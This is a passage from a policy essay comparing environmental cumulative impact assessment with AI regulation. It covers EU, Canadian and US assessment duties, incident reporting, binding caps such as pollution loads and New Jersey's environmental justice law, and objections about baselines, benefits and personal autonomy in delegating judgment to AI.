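Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act imposes a similar duty, the "fundamental rights impact assessment". It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before deploying certain high-risk systems, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it might harm those people, and who will oversee it. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out.

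The assessment covers one organisation's use of one system. Under a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduce, its aim is to identify risks to the rights of "individuals or groups of individuals likely to be affected". In Smuha's terms, this includes individual and collective harm but not societal harm. *Article 27* also lets an organisation rely, "in similar cases", on an assessment that the system's provider has already carried out. If 150 benefits offices adopted the same product, each could adapt the same document, and each version might be accurate about that office's claimants.

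The 20 clinics from the earlier example wouldn't have to write an impact assessment under Article 27, which applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as decisions about benefits, credit and recruitment. Software that reads scans is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the duties for such devices fall mainly on the manufacturer. A manufacturer can test how accurately its product reads scans, but it has little reason to check how many people in the region can still read them.

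Article 27 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. This law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the data protection package still under negotiation. According to the regulation, the main reasons for the delay were that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities that would enforce the rules were ready in time. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, with the rest still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

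Under the Omnibus, high-risk systems already on the market before the new date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If one unit was sold before the date, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. A private lender could therefore install an unchanged 2027 credit-scoring product in 2029 without assessing it. Many systems that organisations already depend on will have no assessment on file, so the European rule leaves out much of what CEQ would have counted as past actions.

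The same law weakened the AI Act's most general rule on staff competence. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Even the older wording would have done little to protect human judgment, since a caseworker may understand an AI benefits system very well and still be unable to decide a claim without it.

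Two requirements in Article 27 could help with counting. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, must supply a standard questionnaire for the assessments, and organisations must notify the national authority of their results. If thousands of organisations send the same authority answers to the same questions, it could add them up. But the law does not require anyone to do so. Article 27 also doesn't require organisations to report how many of their people can still do the work unaided, which is the figure a reviewer assessing the effect on human judgment would most want.

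### Systemic risk is not cumulative risk

Two other European duties concern "systemic" risks, which sounds closer to the environmental idea. One applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, with especially advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not change them.

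A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. It names four risks that every provider must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Providers must also look for other risks, so a provider could study whether its model weakens users' judgment. However, the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and far less capable software that reads scans or sorts forms can also replace human judgment.

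The other duty comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and again before launching features likely to have a critical effect. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance, and the company later publishes a report. Under the Omnibus, this assessment is the first place for regulators to look when an AI system is part of such a platform.

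Both laws cover large effects from a single source but not the combined small effects of many. The provider of a model used in half of Europe's schools might study its effects on pupils. If thirty smaller products together reached the same pupils, there would be no such study, because no provider would have a systemic risk to report.

The Digital Services Act has one provision for reviewing risks across companies. A board of national regulators, working with the Commission, must report every year on the most prominent and recurrent risks in the companies' assessments. This is the nearest thing in these laws to the monitoring body that Smuha wanted. But the report mostly collects what companies have chosen to describe, and listing recurring risks doesn't show their combined effect.

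### American agencies, and the five duties compared

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, giving federal agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing, human oversight, a way to appeal and a written impact assessment. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. "Principal basis" is a narrower test than Canada's "assists", so AI advice that an official merely considers may fall outside it.

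| Duty | What triggers it | What is assessed | Can the public comment? | Can anyone refuse approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (in force) | A system makes or assists a federal decision about someone | One system in one department | Consultation earns points, but there is no formal comment period | The Treasury Board, at Level IV |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2, 2027) | First use of a listed high-risk system by certain organisations | One organisation's use of one system | No | No; the organisation notifies an authority |
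| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | A general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities | One provider's model | No | No prior approval, but the Commission can later restrict a model |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 (in force) | A service has 45 million monthly EU users | One company's service | No | No prior approval, but the Commission can fine the company |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (deadline April 3, 2026) | AI output is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | One agency's use of AI | Agencies seek feedback where appropriate | The agency itself |

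The table omits two questions because their answers are the same in every row. None of the five duties requires the assessor to add in the effects of other organisations' systems, or sets a baseline for what people could do before the systems arrived. An assessor could do both voluntarily, but would have trouble getting the figures.

Some of the data needed for a count already exists. American agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, Canada publishes its assessments, and European authorities will receive theirs. But an inventory records uses rather than effects, so a tool that an agency consults twice a month gets one line, the same as a tool that settles 10,000 claims a week. To estimate how much judgment people have handed over to AI, an analyst would also need to know how many decisions each tool affects and who used to make them.

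### Counting incidents one at a time

Governments could also detect accumulated harm afterwards, through incident reports. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current reporting rules would catch it. The paper borrows from finance, public health and other fields to set eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, and applies them to ten cases.

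The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but were harder to apply to harms that built up from many small incidents. In one case, users of the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-point scale of severity, one image might rate 2 or 3, below the level of 4 that counts as severe, while the millions together rated 4 or 5. In another case, by OpenAI's figures, roughly 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, but each conversation on its own fell below the threshold. Both cases met the criteria only because one criterion groups incidents that share a root cause before anyone judges their severity.

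Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the main AI laws. California's SB 53, which covers the developers of the most advanced models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The AI Act recognises that harm can spread at scale but gives no method for detecting a pattern. By contrast, the rules that accompany the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. If a faulty update causes four outages at a bank, each affecting 30,000 customers, each outage falls below one of DORA's thresholds, 100,000 clients, but the four together exceed it.

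DORA shows that a legislature can require companies to add up separate failures, and that companies can do it. But it requires less than CEQ did, because each firm has to combine only its own failures, not its competitors'. It is also easier to identify the root cause when an update is faulty than when a skill declines, since dozens of products and some bad staffing decisions may have contributed to the decline.

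The study also describes "standing conditions", a category that fits the loss of judgment better. These are harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Under a rule built around incidents, such a harm either counts as a permanent emergency or goes unnoticed. The study suggests copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud, records the usual level, and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm, then get continuous data from developers, before they could set tolerances.

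This would give AI policy something like a baseline and a threshold. But if regulators updated the baseline every year, a profession that lost 3 per cent of its competent practitioners annually would always look normal, even after 20 years, when it would have lost about 46 per cent of them. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for sustained increases in harm as well as sudden ones, which would help if the monitoring period were long enough. Their evidence is limited, because ten cases can't represent every kind of harm and the scoring involved judgment. When they used more exact descriptions of severity, neither the Grok case nor the ChatGPT case reached level 4 in any single category.

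### What firms and agencies do with the duty

All these assessments rely on information held mainly by the organisation being assessed. In "An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments" (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst wrote that their two purposes are to make companies think about social harm early enough to change a design and to leave records lawmakers can learn from. He argued that because outsiders know too little to specify every test, the law has to leave companies a good deal of discretion and depend on their cooperation.

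Selbst expected companies to use that discretion according to their own habits and incentives. Managers want to avoid liability and get products out, so they tend to turn an open question about harm into a form that staff can complete. Companies may also avoid looking for problems they would have to record. Selbst thought this would often defeat the first purpose. The second could still be achieved, because lawmakers can learn from even imperfect records what companies test, what they find difficult and which harms they leave out.

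Experience since then has mostly confirmed the worry. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment but relies on similar cooperation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. When large platforms published their first assessments under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports focused on what users posted and included too little about the platforms' own design.

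The Canadian record is harder to interpret. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the federal police and the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans have assessed systems. But in April 2024, when a register compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated tools across the federal government, the official portal held fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those tools were probably too old for the directive to cover or played no part in decisions about clients, so the gap doesn't prove that departments disobeyed it. Still, anyone who used the published assessments to measure delegation would have missed most of it.

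The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments submit summaries of their compliance and that the public receive an annual summary, which suggests the reviewers wanted a better overview. For Article 27 of the EU AI Act, there will be no record to examine before December 2027.

Selbst's argument is even stronger for cumulative effects. A company has some reason to find out whether its product discriminates, since it might be sued. But it gains nothing from learning that its product, together with 30 others, is leaving a profession short of skilled people, and it doesn't have the other 30 companies' data. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem in incident reporting, where developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. They concluded that reporting should be mandatory.

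## The case for binding limits, and the record of assessment without them

Even if regulators had a full count of the decisions people have handed to AI, none of the assessment duties described so far would require anyone to act on it. NEPA, as interpreted in *Robertson*, doesn't require agencies to act on their findings either. Critics want a binding limit, a level of accumulated harm at which somebody must refuse a project, cut back or repair the damage. Without one, they argue, the 150th permit to fill the marsh does as much harm as the first, even if the report that comes with it is better.

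In Earthjustice's *Comments on Proposed Environmental Justice Rules* (2022), community groups recall insisting for years that at some point a state must deny permits for new polluting facilities in places that already have more than their share. Morris Collin, a former adviser to the head of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argues more broadly in *Cumulative Impacts* (2026) that the real test of an assessment is what happens after it. For a heavily polluted neighbourhood, that might mean restrictions on new industry, but also lead removal, cleaner lorry routes and affordable housing, which different bodies would have to provide.

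Assessment can also delay action. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025), the legal scholar William Boyd noted that a 1976 US law on toxic substances presumed the roughly 65,000 chemicals already on sale to be safe. The EPA took decades to finish assessing even some of the best-known ones. Boyd feared that adding a cumulative study would make the existing process even slower, and preferred simple triggers for early action. A ten-year study of whether AI is eroding doctors' ability to read scans would have the same drawback if clinics kept buying the software in the meantime.

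### What researchers found in the assessments

Three studies spread over three decades examined whether American agencies were properly assessing cumulative impacts, and all three found serious gaps.

McCold and Holman (1995) examined 89 short assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's (CEQ) summary, only 35 of them, or 39 per cent, mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions. This worried CEQ because agencies write far more short assessments than full statements. However, the 89 were a tiny fraction of the roughly 22,500 that agencies would have written in those six months, and may not have been typical.

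Even full statements, which get more time and money, have had weak cumulative analysis. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (Cooper and Canter, 1997) reviewed 33 of them and found that practice had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent and often inadequate. Its recommendations were basic. Analysts should discuss cumulative impacts separately for each resource, summarise them, explain why they dismissed any as insignificant, state the area and period they studied, and describe their methods. Readers need the area and period to check the total and to interpret it, since losing 15 per cent of a single marsh is a much smaller loss than losing 15 per cent of a whole coastline.

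*Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) found many of the same problems in more recent documents. It examined the Bureau of Land Management, which decides on grazing, drilling and other uses of federal land, through lawsuits and appeals that ended between 2010 and 2020 and assessments for decisions in Alaska and Colorado before 2020. The assessments frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely included the citations, methods and scope that official policy recommends. The broad regional studies they relied on included these more often. In court, opponents mostly complained that the analysis was missing altogether. The agency could have learned to avoid losing such cases by adding a few paragraphs on the subject without doing much analysis, although the study doesn't show that this is why the assessments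 fell short of the policy.

Air quality was the exception, and consistently received more detailed analysis than other resources. A likely explanation is that the United States has legal limits on the concentration of common air pollutants, and monitors that measure them, so an analyst knows what to add up and what to compare the total with. If so, a binding limit can improve the assessment as well as the decision. But air pollution is also easier to model than, say, the decline of a bird population, which could also explain the difference.

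Climate change is perhaps the clearest cumulative problem, yet agencies often left it out. *Climate consideration in environmental effects analyses on federal public lands*, a related review of short assessments, found that 37 per cent considered the proposed action's effect on the climate.

### Poor paperwork and damaged rivers

These reviews measure the quality of documents, so they can't show what happened to the rivers, herds and wetlands. Bad documents don't necessarily mean bad outcomes. An official might write one careless page and refuse every permit because the town's mayor objected, while another might write a careful account of the marsh's decline and approve them all.

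The documents also don't show some of the benefits of assessment. If a company learns that its project would need a full statement, it may choose a smaller site or drop the plan before anyone writes anything. An agency may add protective measures so that it can honestly find no significant impact. Both changes would protect the resource, but a researcher who reads only the finished assessments would see at most a short document with little in it.

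The three reviews show that a legal duty to consider cumulative effects often produces weak analysis, which is a good reason to doubt that a similar duty for AI would work by itself. They don't show that the duty is useless, because they weren't designed to test whether assessment protects resources. To test that, researchers would have to follow the resource for years and compare places where agencies did thorough cumulative studies with similar places where they didn't.

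### Assessments that changed decisions

The best evidence in favour of assessment comes from *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis*, a 2026 study of six contested American infrastructure and resource projects between 1962 and 2025. The study examines what would probably have happened if officials had looked only at each project's direct effects. In all six cases, those effects resembled the effects of other projects that the government had approved. In five, officials or courts also had an analysis of wider harm, such as pollution across a watershed or the development that a project would attract, and this gave them grounds to refuse, cancel or substantially restrict the project. Nobody did such an analysis for the sixth project, which degraded a whole river basin that later needed extremely costly restoration.

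This is impressive, but the study chose large, controversial projects whose cumulative effects far exceeded their direct ones. Such projects have determined opponents who will read the assessment and go to court. Few people would do the same when a 40th clinic buys scan-reading software. The evidence also varies by case, from explicit citations in a legal decision to inference from events. The study concludes that cumulative analysis was necessary but not sufficient for limiting harm in cases like these.

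A grazing case suggests that assessment may need to be paired with binding limits. In *Western Watersheds Project v. Bureau of Land Management* (2012), the agency had renewed permits for cattle on five areas of federal land. The habitat of the sage grouse, a ground-nesting bird, was already degraded on all five, largely because of livestock, but the agency kept grazing at essentially the same level. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the renewals violated NEPA because the agency had not studied cumulative impacts sufficiently, a problem that a better study could have fixed. But the court also found that the renewals broke the agency's own land use plans and its rules on rangeland health. Fixing those violations required more than a better study because the rules concerned the condition of the land.

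There is also evidence that enforcing limits improves what they protect. At the National Academies workshop, the economist Janet Currie described research on fine particles, a dangerous form of air pollution. Black Americans consistently breathed more of this pollution than white Americans between 2000 and 2015, but the gap narrowed. Tougher enforcement of the Clean Air Act drove a steep fall in pollution from 2005 to 2009, and that fall accounted for over 60 per cent of the narrowing. Unlike the document reviews, this research measured what people were breathing. Currie also concluded that governments rarely fix a problem they don't measure, which supports the case for assessment. Large areas of the country still have no official monitor for these particles.

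A duty to assess is also fairly easy to weaken. In November 2024, the EPA issued a framework for using cumulative impacts in its policies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unfinished Business* (2026), the Trump administration has since undermined the agency's ability to use it and has not responded to public comments. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that *Seven County* has also eroded cumulative analysis under NEPA. Binding laws can be weakened too. The permitting bill that became law this week weakens several bedrock environmental laws, as Treisman (2026) reports in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*.

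### Nelson's four functions

Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, identifies four functions that the laws covering a problem must together perform. Her CIRCle framework, named after the functions' initials, helps explain why some laws on cumulative harm fail.

| Function | What the laws must do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
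| Conceptualization | Define what to protect, over what area, and how much change is too much | Agencies measure different things, and nobody can combine the results |
| Information | Collect, share and add up data on the resource and the threats to it | People get used to each new level of damage and stop noticing the trend |
| Regulatory intervention | Require, pay or persuade people to do less harm, or have the state repair it | Officials can see the harm growing but have no authority to stop it |
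| Coordination | Connect agencies, levels of government and other groups, and settle disputes | Each agency waits for another to act, or their measures undermine each other |

NEPA's main strength is the information it produces, but it sets no threshold and requires no intervention. The AI laws in the previous section don't do either, and they produce less of the relevant information. Canada's directive at least mentions human judgment, but it doesn't say how much of it the government should retain.

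Each function depends on the others. One hospital might record a scan as "read by a human" whenever a doctor clicks to approve the software's result, while another does so only if the doctor reached a conclusion first. The sum of their figures would be meaningless, even if both reported honestly. A regulator that set a limit based on that sum might penalise the more careful hospital.

Nelson also draws on psychology to explain why information may not lead to action. People discount harm far in the future, and they feel that changing their own small contribution would make no difference. They also show "single action bias", a tendency to worry less once they have done one thing about a problem, and commissioning an assessment could easily be that one thing.

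Hamman (2025), reviewing Nelson's book in *What can law offer the challenge of cumulative effects?*, calls it the most comprehensive account of what law can do about cumulative effects, and suggests that coordination may be the most important of the four functions. Nelson built the framework from research in many disciplines and illustrates it with three detailed case studies. That makes it a good checklist, but it isn't evidence of how often laws with all four functions succeed. The framework also leaves room for responses other than bans. In *Regulatory Intervention*, the chapter on the third function, Nelson (2025) describes limits as one tool among several, alongside offsets, restoration and help in coping with the damage.

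### A cap that many sources share

American water law contains a limit designed for cumulative harm. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, states must list rivers and lakes that are too polluted to meet their standards. For each pollutant responsible, the state then calculates a "total maximum daily load", which is the most that the water can receive and still meet the standard. The state divides this total as follows:

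*Maximum load = shares for pipes + shares for runoff and natural sources + margin of safety*

For example, a river might be able to take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state could give 40 to a factory and two sewage works, allow 50 for farms and natural sources, and hold back 10 in case its calculations are wrong. If the river currently receives 130 kilograms, somebody has to cut back. If a second factory wants to open, the state has to find room within the 100 kilograms, so it can't dismiss the new factory's share as too small to matter.

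The weakness is in the middle term. Regulators write each factory's or sewage works' share into its permit, but most farms need no permit for the fertiliser that rain washes off their fields, so states rely mainly on grants and persuasion. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, released a survey of state officials about older limits of this kind. The limits worked much better where someone could enforce each source's share. Officials reported that about four in five limits had met their targets for pollution from pipes, compared with about one in five for runoff.

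A counterpart for AI would start from how much practice a skill needs. The region with 20 clinics needs 40 doctors who can read a certain scan if the software fails. If a doctor stays competent by reading 500 scans a year without help, the region would need 20,000 unaided readings a year, or 22,000 with a 10 per cent safety margin. If it performs 100,000 scans a year, at least 22 per cent must go to doctors working unaided, and the software can take the rest. Each clinic's share would be 1,100 unaided readings, enough for two doctors.

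Medicine already has minimum practice rules. In the United States, a doctor who reads mammograms must read at least 960 every two years, but the rule does not require reading them without software. The AI version would add that requirement and link each clinic's share to a regional total.

Clinics could also trade their shares. Ten might pay the other ten to do 2,200 unaided readings each, and the region would still have its 40 readers. Nelson warns that such offsets assume one unit of harm or benefit can replace another. A clinic that reads children's scans couldn't safely pay a clinic that reads only adults' scans to keep up the skill for both.

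Informal use of AI would be the counterpart of farm runoff. A regulator could inspect the scan-reading software a clinic has bought, but would struggle to find out whether a doctor had described a difficult scan to a chatbot on a phone. If much of a profession's delegation happens this way, a cap on official systems might appear to work while people's skills kept declining.

### Power to refuse a permit

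New Jersey, by contrast, passed a law in 2020 that can stop a polluting facility because of the pollution and other burdens already around it. According to Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, the law covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills and scrap metal yards, in "overburdened communities". These are small census areas where at least 35 per cent of households have low incomes, at least 40 per cent of residents belong to a minority or a recognised tribe, or at least 40 per cent of households have limited English.

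A company that wants to build there must first write an environmental justice impact statement and hold a public hearing. The state's environment department considers 26 "stressors", meaning conditions that harm health or the environment. If a new facility would cause or contribute to a higher cumulative burden than other communities bear, the department must refuse the permit, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. If a company applies to expand an existing facility or renew its major air permit, the department can impose conditions but cannot refuse.

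The comparison with other communities is a clever solution to a problem that CEQ never solved. Officials often can't say how much total pollution is too much, but they can say whether a neighbourhood has more of it than others. The disadvantage is that a relative limit moves with the overall level of pollution. If pollution doubled everywhere, each neighbourhood would still compare with the rest as it did before.

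Industry and labour groups challenged the department's rules as vague, arbitrary and beyond its powers. A state appeals court rejected every challenge on January 5, 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *NJ Appellate Division Issues Decision Affirming Historic Environmental Justice Rules*. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July to review parts of that ruling. One question is whether the department may treat an old facility as "new" if it had been operating without a required approval. The answer determines whether the facility can lose its permit. The rules remain in force during the review.

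It is too early to say whether the law has reduced pollution. Counting refusals would not settle the question, because a low number could mean either that the department is lenient or that companies have stopped applying for permits they expect it to refuse.

A similar law for AI would let an authority refuse a system because of how much work its users' profession had already delegated to AI. A benefits office that wanted to automate its decisions would report how many caseworkers in the region could still decide claims unaided. If the region had fewer of these caseworkers than comparable regions, and the new system would reduce the number further, the authority would have to refuse unless the office showed a compelling need, such as a backlog that left people without food.

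The law would need to require the authority to compare each region with its own condition at a fixed earlier date, as well as with other regions, because AI could weaken judgment in every region at once and no region would then look worse than the others. If the law also kept New Jersey's gentler treatment of existing facilities, and every office rushed to install its system before the law took effect, the authority could impose conditions on those systems, such as regular unaided practice, but could not remove them.

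### A right that the total can breach

A court can also find that accumulated harm has breached a right, even if each project was lawful when officials approved it. The leading example is *Yahey v. British Columbia*, which the Supreme Court of British Columbia decided in June 2021. The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province, have a treaty right to hunt, fish and trap on their traditional land. The treaty also lets the government take up land for uses such as mining and logging. Over several decades, officials had approved thousands of wells, roads, pipelines and logging areas, until 85 per cent of the territory in question lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

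The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if the community had no meaningful ability left to exercise its rights. Justice Emily Burke rejected this and asked whether the development as a whole had significantly or meaningfully diminished those rights. She found that it had, and that the province lacked an adequate way to assess and manage cumulative effects. She barred the province from authorising more activities that would add to the breach, but suspended the order for six months so the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal. In 2023 the two sides signed an agreement that included a limit of 750 hectares a year on new disturbance by the oil and gas industry in the area. The ruling therefore led to a cap, which the community had a legal right to demand.

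For AI delegation, the closest existing right is the right to human review of an automated decision. In the earlier benefits agency example, reviewers caught fewer wrong decisions after the experienced staff retired, even though every claimant still got a human review. A court that followed the reasoning in *Yahey* might ask whether years of automation had meaningfully diminished the right and, if so, order the agency to stop automating until its reviewers were competent again.

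Such a case would be difficult to bring. The Blueberry River First Nations hold their rights as a community under a treaty with one government. A benefit claimant has only an individual right, usually against a single organisation, and nobody has a right to a skilled profession. Lawmakers could create a broader right and let a patients' or claimants' association enforce it, but someone would still have to prove the loss, and a decline in skill cannot be mapped as roads and wells can. A court is also likely to act late. By the time Burke ruled, most of the land was already close to a disturbance.

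### Cost, arbitrariness and lost benefits

Opponents of such limits can object first to the extra work. If each unaided reading took a doctor eight minutes longer than checking the software's result, the region's 22,000 readings would take about 2,900 extra hours a year. That is less than the work of two full-time doctors, spread across 20 clinics, which seems reasonable for keeping 40 readers. Setting such limits for hundreds of skills could add much more work, so governments would have to choose the skills that matter most and take longest to rebuild.

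Nelson notes that limits on results give businesses more flexibility than rules about equipment, but may cost regulators more to enforce because they have to keep measuring. A rule that a doctor must sign every report is easy to check, but it does little for the doctor's judgment because signing takes no skill.

A second objection is that any number would be arbitrary. Nobody knows whether a doctor needs 300 unaided readings a year or 800, and the evidence is probably weaker for skills such as judging whether a witness is honest. Nelson answers that science can guide a threshold but can't choose it, because people have to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it. New Jersey's experience suggests that a careful process can help such choices survive in court. The department spent two years drafting its rules, held ten public sessions and five hearings, and responded to nearly 500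 comments. But a number set by a good process, though legitimate, can still be wrong. If 500 readings were too few, the region would pay for the limit and still end up without doctors who can read unaided. Regulators would need to test doctors' skills regularly and adjust the number.

The most serious objection is that some people would lose the benefit of AI. If the software misses one fewer cancer per thousand scans than a doctor does, reading 22,000 scans a year without it would mean 22 more missed cancers. This would be hard to defend to the patients. Pollution caps rarely create such a problem, because the pollution itself benefits nobody.

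A limit on delegation can still let clinics use the software on every patient. A doctor can read the scan and record a conclusion before the software checks it, and a colleague can then look at any disagreement. This gives the doctor practice while the patient still gets both readings. Doctors could also practise on old scans for which the diagnosis is known. Either option is much less restrictive than the economist Daron Acemoglu's proposal to cap the accuracy of AI. A limit should therefore probably require a certain amount of practice rather than restrict when clinics can use the software.

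A second program from another company could read the scans if the first one failed, so some opponents would go further and ask why the region needs human readers at all. But a second program would not train new doctors or supply inspectors who could tell whether either program was any good. Buying one is what Nelson calls a coping strategy. In California, for instance, public money helps households deepen their wells when farms lower the groundwater, so that the farms can keep pumping. As Nelson points out, deeper wells do nothing for the plants and animals that also need the water.

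Coping might still be the right choice for some skills, if a society prefers cheaper and better services to keeping people in practice. Nelson accepts that people may decide to tolerate more change to something they once protected, but warns against deciding this one project at a time, because the standard can then slip unnoticed. A health ministry that no longer wanted to preserve scan-reading skills could openly lower the limit of 40 readers for the whole region before the clinics had lost the doctors.

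## The case against the analogy

Supporters of assessment and supporters of limits disagree about what should be done with a count, but both assume that human judgment is enough like a marsh for the count to make sense. Sceptics doubt this. Some of their arguments are stronger than others, and several would change how a review is designed without refuting the idea.

### No untouched state to measure from

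Cumulative impact assessment can compare a marsh with the 200 hectares it covered before anyone filled it, but a sceptic can question whether human judgment has an equivalent baseline. Long before AI, writing spared people from memorising, calculators spared them arithmetic, and bureaucracies replaced much of their officials' discretion with manuals and forms. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, observe that people are not a fixed point of reference, because tools such as print and the search engine changed how they think. They also question whether a human baseline free of AI's influence still exists.

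Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office used their own discretion in 80 per cent of claims in 1960. That share had fallen to 40 per cent by 2000, after rulebooks were introduced, and is 30 per cent now that the caseworkers have AI. An analyst who starts from 1960 finds a loss of 50 percentage points and attributes a fifth of it to AI, while one who starts from 2000 finds a loss of ten points and attributes all of it to AI.

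Environmental analysts have the same difficulty, although it is hard to see in the marsh example. Nelson points out that much environmental law assumes ecosystems are static, when in fact they keep changing and have no "natural" equilibrium. *Baselining nature* (Ureta, Lekan and von Hardenberg, 2020) describes how regulators and consultants use a baseline in their rules and reports until people treat it as a fact.

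Even with an agreed starting date, an assessor must estimate what would have happened anyway. Schemes for replacing cleared habitat usually promise "no net loss" of biodiversity, and Pannell Discussions' *437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (2025) discusses what that loss should be measured against. Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of healthy woodland. If the woodland would have stayed healthy, the developer owes a replacement worth 100 hectares. If it would have lost 40 per cent of its value anyway, the developer owes only 60. *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* (Maron, Brownlie and colleagues, 2018) argues that policymakers often leave this comparison unclear, which contributes to poor estimates of losses and gains. An analyst of AI would have to make a similar correction. If retirements alone would have reduced a region's scan readers from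 100 to 80, and only 40 remain, the software accounts for at most 40 of the 60 lost readers.

So a review can use a chosen baseline instead of a natural one. It needs to state a date and an ability, such as deciding a claim with the rulebook but without the software, and critics can argue for a different choice of either. The sceptic is still right that the baseline is hard to measure in practice. Old maps may show where a marsh used to end, but few offices recorded how well their caseworkers decided claims unaided, and caseworkers who have never used AI get harder to find every year.

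### Better decisions for more people

Handing decisions to AI can improve them, unlike filling a marsh, which never improves the marsh. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can correct poor decisions and reach people who cannot find or afford a professional. They call the question "comparative and distributional", meaning that the answer depends on what people would have done otherwise and on who gains.

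Suppose 1,000 tenants a year face eviction although each has a valid legal defence. Advisers help 200 of them, and the other 800 get no help. Then the 800 start asking a chatbot. The advisers use it too, and do slightly worse because they have stopped checking its answers.

| Tenants who find their defence | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with an adviser | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
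| 800 without an adviser | 160 (20%) | 480 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 640 (64%) |

A reviewer who looked only at the advisers would report a decline, although nearly twice as many tenants now find their defence.

Supporters of review can accept this comparison and ask who could make it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", which shows that many decision-makers using the same algorithm can leave society worse off even if it makes each of them more accurate. This can happen because they all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, independently. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all switch to the same program, which wrongly rejects only 10 per cent, each employer halves its errors, but one good applicant in ten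 is now rejected by all of them. No employer could discover this from its own records.

According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, whether such uniformity arises depends on conditions such as how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how closely people follow them. They also worry about accountability, because people can question a doctor or lawyer and hold them responsible, but may get a single opaque answer from a chatbot and have no recourse if it is wrong. Their article is a call for research and offers no new data. They define delegation more narrowly than usual, as acting on an AI system's answer with little checking or thought, and concede that existing studies have not shown this to be widespread.

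The comparative objection should change what a review contains. An environmental impact statement compares a project with its alternatives, and an AI review would likewise have to compare the tenants' gains with the advisers' losses and show who gains and who loses. But the objection also strengthens the case for assessing the total effect, because only someone who looked at all ten employers together would notice the excluded applicants.

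### The freedom to hand over a decision

People who live downwind of a smelter never agreed to breathe its smoke, but someone who asks a chatbot to write a wedding speech has chosen to do so. If the habit weakens their ability to write, they are the one harmed. A government that monitored such habits to protect people's judgment could threaten their freedom more than the chatbot does.
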